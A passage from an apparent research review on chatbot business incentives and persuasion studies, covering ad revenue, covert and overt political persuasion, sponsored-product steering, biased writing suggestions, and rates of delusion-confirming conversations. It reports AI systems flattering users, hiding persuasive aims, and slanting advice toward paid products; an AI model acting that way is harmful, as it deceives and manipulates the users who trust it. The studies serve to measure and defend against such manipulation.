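- **Subscription.** The extra hour earns nothing directly. But if a plan costs $10 a month, the hour pays for itself if it makes the user just one in a thousand likelier to renew for another month. A flat fee therefore discourages idle chat but not chat that builds attachment.
- **Advertising.** The hour pays if the ads shown during it earn more than a cent. Character.AI's ads brought in only about 36 cents for each dollar it spent on computing.
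- **Usage-based pricing.** If users pay by the message, every extra message earns money, so the company has the most direct reason to prolong a conversation. Users can also see what it costs them, which gives them a reason to stop. The incentive differs for a developer who rents another company's model and charges users a flat fee, because the developer then pays for each extra reply and the model's owner profits from it.

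Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. The company later blamed its bankruptcy partly on legal costs, but said in its filings that the business would have been unsustainable even without them, according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. A company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of just over $32 million and plans to keep it running, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer will also get adult users' chat histories. The sale still needed court approval, with a hearing set for December 7 and 8.

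Demand for companion apps is still growing. PYMNTS puts their mobile revenue at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times that of the same quarter in 2023. But revenue alone doesn't show that a companion app is succeeding as a business, and Character.AI had revenue too.

### Advertising at the end of 2026

ChatGPT has carried ads since February 2026. By October 21, the ads had spread to 89 countries and had been used by more than 100,000 advertisers (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*), up from 20,000 advertisers in late August (The Information, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*). The software that picks the ads uses several turns of the conversation to infer what a person may want (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*).

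ChatGPT ad sales have grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put them at $1 billion a year at the end of August, based on recent sales. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) put the rate at $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday, though it may well drop back.

Google has moved more slowly on ads in its chatbot, Gemini. It shows ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, and in October it extended them to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). For the Gemini app, it was still hiring an engineering director to develop ads that draw on several messages in a chat (Horne, 2026, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*).

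Ads in an assistant may not reward long conversations as much as ads in a feed do. At the post-Cyber Monday rate, ChatGPT's ads earn about $2.50 a year for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. Character.AI's ads were earning about the same per monthly user, from people who averaged two hours a day. ChatGPT's users surely spend much less time than that on average. The comparison is rough, because the two companies count users differently and many people see no ads. Still, it suggests that advertisers value a few minutes with someone choosing a washing machine more than an evening of role-play. OpenAI would then have more to gain from conversations about shopping than from longer conversations. (Whether advertisers could also influence the answers is a separate problem.)

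### If every company's model were equally good

Nobody has seen this market during a capability plateau, so any claim about how companies would compete is inference.

A plateau might make retention tactics worse. A company that can't offer a smarter model has to attract people another way, and a likeable personality is cheap to build. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that people would have found the typical 2025 model more engaging if it had been warmer. Memory would also help keep users, because anyone who switched would have to start again with an assistant that knew nothing about them. Computing would probably keep getting cheaper too, which would make it more profitable to keep people talking. Character.AI's ad revenue alone would have covered its computing bill if the bill had been about two-thirds lower.

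On the other hand, if models are equally good, companies might have to compete on price and trust. Users who resent clingy goodbyes could switch without losing quality, so those goodbyes would drive more of them away. Trust also matters more once an assistant can read its user's email and spend their money. A company that earns a cut of transactions, as Meta plans to with Muse, needs users to hand over tasks, and they may hesitate if the assistant seems manipulative.

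Competition can only discourage tactics that users notice and object to. It would probably get rid of chatbots that beg people to stay, since people in the farewell study disliked them so much. It would do less to discourage teasers, which people recognized as manipulative but didn't hold against the app. It would also do less to discourage flattery, which Conlon and Schwardmann found in all 102 models they tested, even though the models came from 17 competing companies. Lower prices might not help much either, because a company that charges users less has more reason to sell ads.

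## How much can a chatbot change minds when it argues openly?

The longer people talk to an assistant, the more chances it has to change what they believe. In experiments where a chatbot openly argues for a position, one conversation usually moves opinion by 2 to 15 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the change fades within months, and it is unclear how many people would have such conversations if nobody paid them to.

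### The standard experiment

Researchers first ask people how far they agree with a statement, such as that the government should build more housing, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then assign people at random to two groups. One group talks to a chatbot that has instructions to argue for a particular side. The control group usually talks to a chatbot about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone answers the question again, and the researchers compare the groups:

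effect = average opinion after persuasion − average opinion after the control conversation

If the first group ends at 58 and the control group at 49, the effect is 9 points. The control group matters because people may change their answers a little just from being asked twice.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. People could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted nine minutes. GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 10.5 points in conversation and by 6.9 points when people only read a 200-word message it had written. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

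### Tuning matters more than size

The researchers varied the size of the models, their tuning, their instructions and what they knew about the user.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's later tuning of GPT-4o (March 2025 version compared with August 2024) | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
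| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times more computing in the model's original training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model, leading models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Personalization | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Tuning made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the best instructions made them 27% more persuasive. Persuasiveness rose by 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in computing, so matching the gain from OpenAI's later tuning of GPT-4o would take more than a hundredfold increase.

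The persuasion reward model works like the ones companies train on users' approval, except that it predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. The researchers trained it on more than 56,000 conversations. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone with modest resources could do the same, without the safeguards large companies put on their models.

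Personalization made the model only slightly more persuasive, whether researchers just gave it information about the person or also trained it on such information. A personal AI assistant's notes about its user may therefore add little to its persuasiveness, at least when it argues openly.

Most chatbots are much less persuasive than they could be. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the best model, instructions, tuning and personalization would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average setup they tested. Among people who disagreed at first, they estimated it would move opinion by 26.1 points. If capabilities plateau, that upper limit would stay roughly where it is, but companies and political campaigns could still bring ordinary chatbots much closer to it.

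### The cost in accuracy

The most persuasive chatbots made many factual claims. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values worked less well.

A fact-checking model, whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive setups, chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average setup. David Rand, a senior author, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a chatbot that runs out of accurate evidence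 "has to start grasping at straws".

False claims may be a side effect of making many claims rather than what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Conspiracy theories

Whether a chatbot has to give up accuracy to persuade people also depends on whether its position is true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. GPT-4o lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 11.9 when it argued in favour, even though about nine in ten of the theories were false. A version of GPT-4o without OpenAI's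 safeguards had similar effects.

The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It could still lower belief in conspiracy theories by 11.0 points, but now raised it by only 4.6. Among its claims supporting the theories, the share that were clearly false fell from 23% to 6%. The instruction removed most of the chatbot's ability to persuade people of conspiracy theories, but little of its ability to debunk them. A company could add such an instruction during a plateau, and could also train a model to refuse. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

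People seemed to prefer the chatbot that misled them. They rated its arguments stronger and more informative than the debunking chatbot's, and rated the two equally unbiased. The researchers suggest that the misleading chatbot may have seemed less adversarial because it supported a theory people already found partly credible. If so, it would appeal to people for much the same reason a sycophantic chatbot does.

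An earlier study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), found that people still believed less in their conspiracy theory two months after a chatbot argued against it. Correction can also work after a chatbot has misled someone. When GPT-4o had argued for a theory, a second conversation correcting its false claims left people believing the theory slightly less than they had at the start, but this remedy works only if somebody knows that the first conversation was misleading.

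### Voters and campaign advertisements

In a *Nature* study published in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters in real elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points, and about a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

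Chatbots had more effect on people who opposed the candidate the chatbot supported. *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reported that the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters by almost 4 points, and that chatbots moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. The largest shift came in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Most voters had probably heard far less about psychedelics than about Trump, so a chatbot would have had more to tell them.

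The researchers instructed the chatbots to stick to facts, but those supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims in all three countries. A model told to stick to facts can still mislead people if what it has learned is wrong or lopsided.

Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. That figure isn't directly comparable with a shift on a 100-point scale of support, because a person can move from 20 to 25 and still vote the same way. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) therefore compared a video with chatbots in one experiment. Some people watched a 30- to 60-second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. Others discussed the policy with one of four chatbots. The video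 raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3.

The chatbots changed people's minds more than the video advertisement did, but they also took up more of people's time. In a typical conversation, the chatbot wrote over 600 words, far more than such a short video could contain. An advertisement can also reach people who would never agree to discuss immigration with a chatbot. Chen and colleagues planned a second comparison, on the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. They instead used an estimate from an earlier study, which put the advertisement's effect at 5.9 points and the chatbots' at 13.6.

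That earlier study had found no significant difference between advertisements and an older model. Chen and colleagues conclude that greater general capability has made models more persuasive. If so, a plateau in capability would limit persuasion more than the British experiments suggest. But companies also changed their tuning between these models, and the comparison can't separate the effect of tuning from that of capability.

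The results also cast doubt on the advice to use more facts. In a second experiment, with newer models, an instruction to rely on information increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Without that instruction, GPT-5 was unusually likely to urge people to act, for example by calling their state representative. Conversations with such appeals tended to change opinions more, though a chatbot may make these appeals mainly to people who are already changing their minds.

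### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with people who persuade for sport or for a living, a harder comparison than short videos. The opponents included world championship debaters, who prepared in advance and competed for bonuses of £1,000. The people they tried to persuade were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI.

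The AI moved opinion on British policy issues by about 14 points, roughly 4 to 6 more than the debaters. Coaching that let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments didn't close the gap. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Half of these canvassers had held more than about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It normally replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Even old models write quickly, so this advantage would remain if capabilities plateaued. It might disappear in speech, where people don't have to type.

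People were bad at noticing when a persuader told them something false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted people again, between five and ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining advantage of 1.5 points matters much less than the immediate results suggest.

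### From opinions to actions

The same experiments also tested behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, when the researchers offered people another £1, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

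People can also change what they do without changing their minds much. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Using facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst of eight ways to get people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

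This is probably because the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. An assistant might therefore affect politics more by prompting its user to act on existing views than by arguing against those views. But signing a petition takes only a minute, and these results may not apply to more demanding actions.

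### Where persuasion falls short

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that two supposed advantages of chatbots, tailoring arguments and holding conversations, made little difference to how much they persuaded people. About 1,800 Americans took part in an experiment on immigration, and a similar number took part in one on schools. GPT-4 gave some participants a generic message and others a message tailored to their traits and beliefs. It argued with a third group over six turns, and encouraged a fourth to talk through their own reasons for changing their minds. The approaches generally moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and none clearly beat the generic message. Encouraging people to find their own reasons was often the least effective.

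The finding on tailoring fits the larger British experiments, because a gain of 0.4 points would have been too small for Argyle and colleagues to detect, but the finding on conversation does not, since GPT-4.5 gained 3.6 points from being able to converse. Argyle and colleagues found that their messages and conversations contained largely the same arguments, so the difference may be that people who talked to their chatbot heard little that was new.

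Chatbots may also be better at creating doubt than conviction. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, GPT-4 talked with 1,968 people, trying to make them more sure of their political views, trying to make them less sure, or discussing something else. It reduced people's confidence for up to 21 days but could not increase it. However, Rathje and colleagues' chatbot did make people more certain when it validated their views on subjects such as gun control, and Costello and colleagues' chatbots could raise belief about as easily as lower it. The people in Costello and colleagues' experiments had chosen theories they were unsure about, so they had more room to become confident than someone who is already 90% sure.

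A chatbot also loses influence when people think it is taking sides. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports this effect in conversations where ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. If a company openly used its assistant to argue for a party, many users could therefore discount what it said.

### What the experiments cannot show

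Researchers recruited the participants in these experiments, generally paid them, and chose or prompted the topic. An ordinary user can ignore a political argument or change the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues think the hardest part of persuading people outside a survey may be getting them to have a long, fact-filled conversation about politics. If a chatbot moves opinion by 10 points among people who engage with it, but only one person in a hundred does, the average moves by only a tenth of a point.

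People in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have put them on guard or made them more willing to listen. They heard only one side in the conversation, whereas voters in a real campaign also hear from the other candidate, the news and friends.

A personal assistant could be more or less persuasive than these chatbots. It already has its user's attention and perhaps their trust, while the experiments mostly paired strangers. It can also return to a subject many times, which might renew an effect that would otherwise fade. But its user normally chooses the subject, and may just want a summary of both sides. Most of these experiments measured the effect of a single conversation on each issue, not of months of ordinary use. A field comparison of overt persuasion with stealth persuasion, where users don't know the aim,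 comes closer to measuring that.

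## Can an assistant steer its users' beliefs without their noticing?

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up attacks on white farmers in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then brought up the attacks, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to address "white genocide", SpaceDaily reported. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without permission and bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

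The episode lasted a few hours, and anyone reading the answers could see that something was wrong. A subtler edit might go unnoticed for months. Experiments suggest that such an edit has little effect when the assistant has to raise the subject itself, but can have a large effect when users have asked for advice.

### Quieter routes

Suppose a father asks his assistant whether his daughter should use social media. It could search only for the benefits and cite what it finds. It could tell him that most teenagers come to no harm and omit that some are seriously harmed. If he asks it to open an account for her, it could choose settings that suit the platform, and he might never change them, since people tend to keep defaults. If he writes to her school about phones, it could suggest sentences that favor one side. If he wants an app to limit her screen time, it could recommend one whose maker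 paid for the mention. Every statement could be true, and he would notice the slant only if he knew what the assistant had left out.

### Eight weeks of hidden advocacy

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's minds during ordinary use. They built their own chatbot platform, with web search and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks before the experiment began, so that they would know and trust it. Those who already used another assistant could transfer their preferences to it.

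The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. Everyone was paid to have at least ten conversations a week with a chatbot. In the stealth group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The instruction limited the argument to one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without that instruction, but at the end, people in one of them each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

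Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits into conversations about jobs, money and AI. But after five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised that share to 60%. Overall, the chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

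The table shows how far people moved toward the side the chatbot argued for. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which contain the effects reasonably compatible with the data. For the second row, the researchers counted support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote in favour.

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to basic income (standard deviations) | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
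| Hypothetical vote (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The tenfold gap probably overstates the lasting difference. The researchers measured the overt effect right after the conversation, whereas someone in the stealth group might have seen their last mention weeks before the effect was measured. In the British experiments on overt persuasion, around 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the same happened here, the overt effect would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.14, still four times the stealth effect. Velez and colleagues had planned a later survey that could have checked this, but dropped it because the first result was so small.

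### The effect on those who saw it

Since 40% of the stealth group never met a mention, the average understates the effect on those who did. A simple correction divides the effect by the share exposed:

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations

This assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on people who never saw basic income mentioned, which is reasonable because their chatbot otherwise behaved normally. Velez and colleagues also used a stricter calculation that counted only people whose chatbot argued its assigned side. The instruction raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136.

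Both figures are less than a fifth of the overt effect, so rare exposure can't be the whole explanation. The mentions were also short, with the sentences that named basic income totaling about 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in an overt one. Repetition didn't seem to make up for this. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but their views moved no further.

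The effect may also have worn off quickly. It was 0.099 among people who, in the 24 hours before the final survey, had talked about a topic where a mention would fit. But the researchers looked at this group only after seeing the results, and people who talk about the economy may differ from those who don't, so this is weak evidence.

Some users became suspicious. On five-point scales, the stealth group rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher on seeming biased. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But these differences are small. An average rise of 0.13 points is what you would see if 13 people in 100 raised their rating by one point and the rest didn't change theirs. The group sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the chatbot just as much. They had also read in the consent form that they might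 encounter persuasive material, which ordinary users aren't told.

### Questions people bring themselves

The experiment is reassuring about companies slipping politics into conversations about other things, because natural openings are rare. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%. A company could make its assistant raise such subjects more often or argue for longer, but users would be more likely to notice, as they did with Grok. A determined company might still steer users more effectively than the experiment did, since the experiment used a mild instruction and a model that hadn't been tuned to persuade.

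The result is much weaker evidence about what happens when users ask the question. Velez and colleagues ran a shorter experiment on the same platform that comes closer to this situation. During the familiarization period, they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a randomly chosen half, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, to word its web searches so that they turned up favourable evidence, and to cite that evidence. For the other half, it gave a balanced account.

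People who got the one-sided version became 0.168 standard deviations more favourable to social media, about five times the stealth effect on basic income. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, and by the end of the main experiment, about nine weeks after the instruction was removed, it was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant. The effect on one belief lasted longer than most, and eight weeks after the first survey these people were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. A biased choice of sources may distort people's idea of what the evidence shows for longer than it shifts their opinions, though this is based on only one question out of five.

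The researchers regard this test as close to overt persuasion because they told people what to talk about. But nobody told users that the chatbot favored one side. The father who asks about his daughter would be in much the same position.

### Suggested wording

People also ask assistants to help them write, so a slanted assistant could influence the opinions they express. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions for continuing their sentences from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to favour one side.

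In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had received favourable suggestions said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Critical suggestions moved people the other way by a similar amount. Most participants didn't accept every suggestion, and on average they wrote 63% of their sentences without help. Yet few noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with it and 30% of those who disagreed said the suggestions were unbalanced.

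Jakesch and colleagues offer several explanations. The suggestions may have contained new arguments. They may also have made one opinion easier to express, as a default option would, and people may then have inferred what they thought from what they had written.

A later study suggests that an AI's writing suggestions can sway even people who don't use them. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty. Those who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point toward the AI's position on a five-point scale, including people who accepted none of them. Around three-quarters thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced. Warning people that the AI can make mistakes, as chatbot disclaimers do, gave little protection.

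In both studies, researchers deliberately biased the model. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) looked at ordinary models with no instruction to take sides. British adults wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions, and Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT wrote other versions based on what they had said. The writers could edit these versions but did so only 23% of the time, and they preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases.

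Readers who didn't know which versions were the AI's judged the opinions in those versions to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they didn't want to seem more extreme. A later group was warned that AI tends to have this effect, but they edited no more often and liked the AI's versions just as much. The AI versions were also slightly more persuasive to readers, so a writing assistant can affect the opinions of people who never use it. The study measured how writers came across to others, not whether their own views changed.

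### Advice that somebody paid for

Shopping gives companies a more obvious motive to slant advice than politics does. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of more than 5,000. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing without influence would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some people used a search engine that put sponsored books near the top, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

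Afterwards, people who had noticed any bias named the books they thought the system had favoured. The last column shows the share of those books that were sponsored, counting zero for people who noticed no bias.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
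| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first made little difference, so the chatbot must have influenced shoppers mainly through its descriptions. It praised the sponsored books lavishly, but the praise didn't predict which conversations ended in a sponsored choice. The best predictors were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. A shopper is unlikely to notice this, because a dull description of an unfamiliar book doesn't seem suspicious.

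The choices did little obvious harm. People could give up their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had influenced kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, only about 5% of people in the persuasion groups switched to the dollar. But the catalogue contained popular books at similar prices, so a sponsored one was probably as good as any other. A sponsored mortgage or medicine could be much worse than the alternatives.

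Models will also recommend sponsored products that cost more. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently nudged them to. In the paper's own tests, users could largely counter the nudge by adding a short request, such as asking for a table. The most effective wording cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on ten open models and to zero on two from OpenAI. Such requests help people who suspect a slant. All these experiments tested models that had been told to promote a product, and they don't show that any company gives its assistant such instructions.

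### Labels and motives

The "Sponsored" labels and the warning lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The labelled version ran a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants, and a drop of about 12 points is within the margin of error. Labels might help a little, but more than half of the people shown them still chose a sponsored book.

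Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in an earlier experiment, *GenAI Advertising*. They added personalized product mentions to a chatbot's answers and tested it on 179 people. About half of those shown an on-screen disclosure still didn't notice any advertising. When there was no disclosure, people rated answers with ads as more credible and helpful than answers without them.

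Telling people what the chatbot has been instructed to do seems to work better. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy in July 2026 with a chatbot that argued for it and was told to hide that aim. With no label, the chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent "AI-generated" label made no difference (13.1 points), because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

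People who see the instructions learn why the system says what it says, while those who see the label learn only what it is, which the European Union's AI Act has required chatbots to disclose since August 2026. Salvi and colleagues similarly suspect that their labels failed because shoppers who learned which books were sponsored didn't connect this with the chatbot's lukewarm remarks about the others. The two experiments also differed in subject, and people may resist political persuasion more than a pitch for a novel. Disclosing instructions works only if the company reports them honestly, which a company intent on hidden persuasion would not do.

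### Small effects and a billion users

A shift of one percentage point is hard to detect in an experiment, but one percent of a billion users is ten million people. Even rare requests become numerous at this scale. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. That would be 100,000 of every billion conversations.

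Small effects add up when they push in the same direction on the same question and last until people act. A close election is the clearest case. Mor Naaman, a researcher on both autocomplete studies, told Science News that changing 20,000 votes in Pennsylvania could be enough to swing one. If a state had seven million voters and half of them used the same assistant, the assistant would have to change the vote of about one user in 175. The one-point estimate from the basic income experiment would be more than enough, but its interval includes zero, and people hold firmer views about candidates than about basic income.

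Effects on a group can cancel out when they push people in different directions. In the basic income experiment, the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed. Opponents moved toward basic income by 0.057 standard deviations and supporters moved away from it by 0.022. Since there were nearly twice as many supporters, the overall average moved by only about 0.006. Flattery would also partly cancel out in a vote count, because it tells each side that it is right. Advertising can cancel out too, since two airlines that pay for the same number of recommendations gain no customers from each other. But bad advice still harms the people who get it, even when the total doesn't change. The travellers who took more expensive flights still paid more.

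With several providers, the overall push on public opinion is an average of their slants, weighted by how many people use each one:

overall shift = sum of (share of users × shift among those users)

Suppose one assistant has half the users and moves them two points to the left, while its competitors move the other half two points to the right. The overall shift is zero, but it would be two points to the left if everyone used the first assistant. Having more providers makes the shifts more likely to cancel out if the providers' slants are unrelated. With four equally popular assistants, the typical overall shift would then be half as large as with one.

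Slants that come from training methods all companies share won't cancel out. Röttger and colleagues tested three models from competing companies and found no measure on which two of them significantly distorted people's writing in opposite directions. Training on people's approval probably explains much of this, because the qualities that writers liked came with the ones they didn't. When the researchers picked drafts that stayed closer to the writer's own position, the exaggeration fell by more than half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's version dropped from 59% to 49%.

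A deliberate slant by a dominant provider is different because nothing offsets it. One edit reaches every user the same day, and a user who checks an answer with a friend may get the same slant from the friend's assistant. Uniformity also makes the slant easier to catch, since outsiders can ask the assistant the same questions every week and compare the answers. A slant that varied with the notes an assistant keeps on each user would be much harder to detect this way. After the South Africa episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, according to SpaceDaily. Publishing them would expose another crude edit to the prompts, but not a slant that came from tuning the model.

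## How common are severe harms, and who suffers them?

Severe harms from chatbots appear to be rare, and the people most at risk seem to be those already in distress or short of support. But chatbots have more than a billion users, so even a rare harm can affect many thousands of people. It is much less clear how often chatbots cause these harms rather than attract people who were heading for a crisis anyway.

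### 1.5 million conversations

The largest count comes from *Who's in Charge?*, for which Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of distortion. A conversation can distort a user's beliefs, for example if the assistant agrees that the government is plotting against them. It can distort their value judgments if they let the assistant decide whether they are a good person, and their actions if they send a partner a message the assistant wrote that doesn't reflect what they care about.

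The researchers usually couldn't see what users did afterwards, so they mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk of such a distortion. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose standard, since "moderate" would count as agreeing with "severe".

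| Distortion | What counts as severe | Rate | Cases per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 | 77,000 |
| Value judgments | The user leaves moral judgment to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 |

The researchers consider 100 million conversations a conservative daily total for a large chatbot. But the last column counts conversations rather than people, and one person who returns every night to the same theory could account for dozens of them. The column's figures also depend on other assistants having the same rates as Claude, though their models and users differ.

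The risk was highest when people discussed their private lives. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Since software made up about 40% of the conversations, the overall rates probably understate the risk for someone who uses a pocket assistant mainly to talk about their private life.

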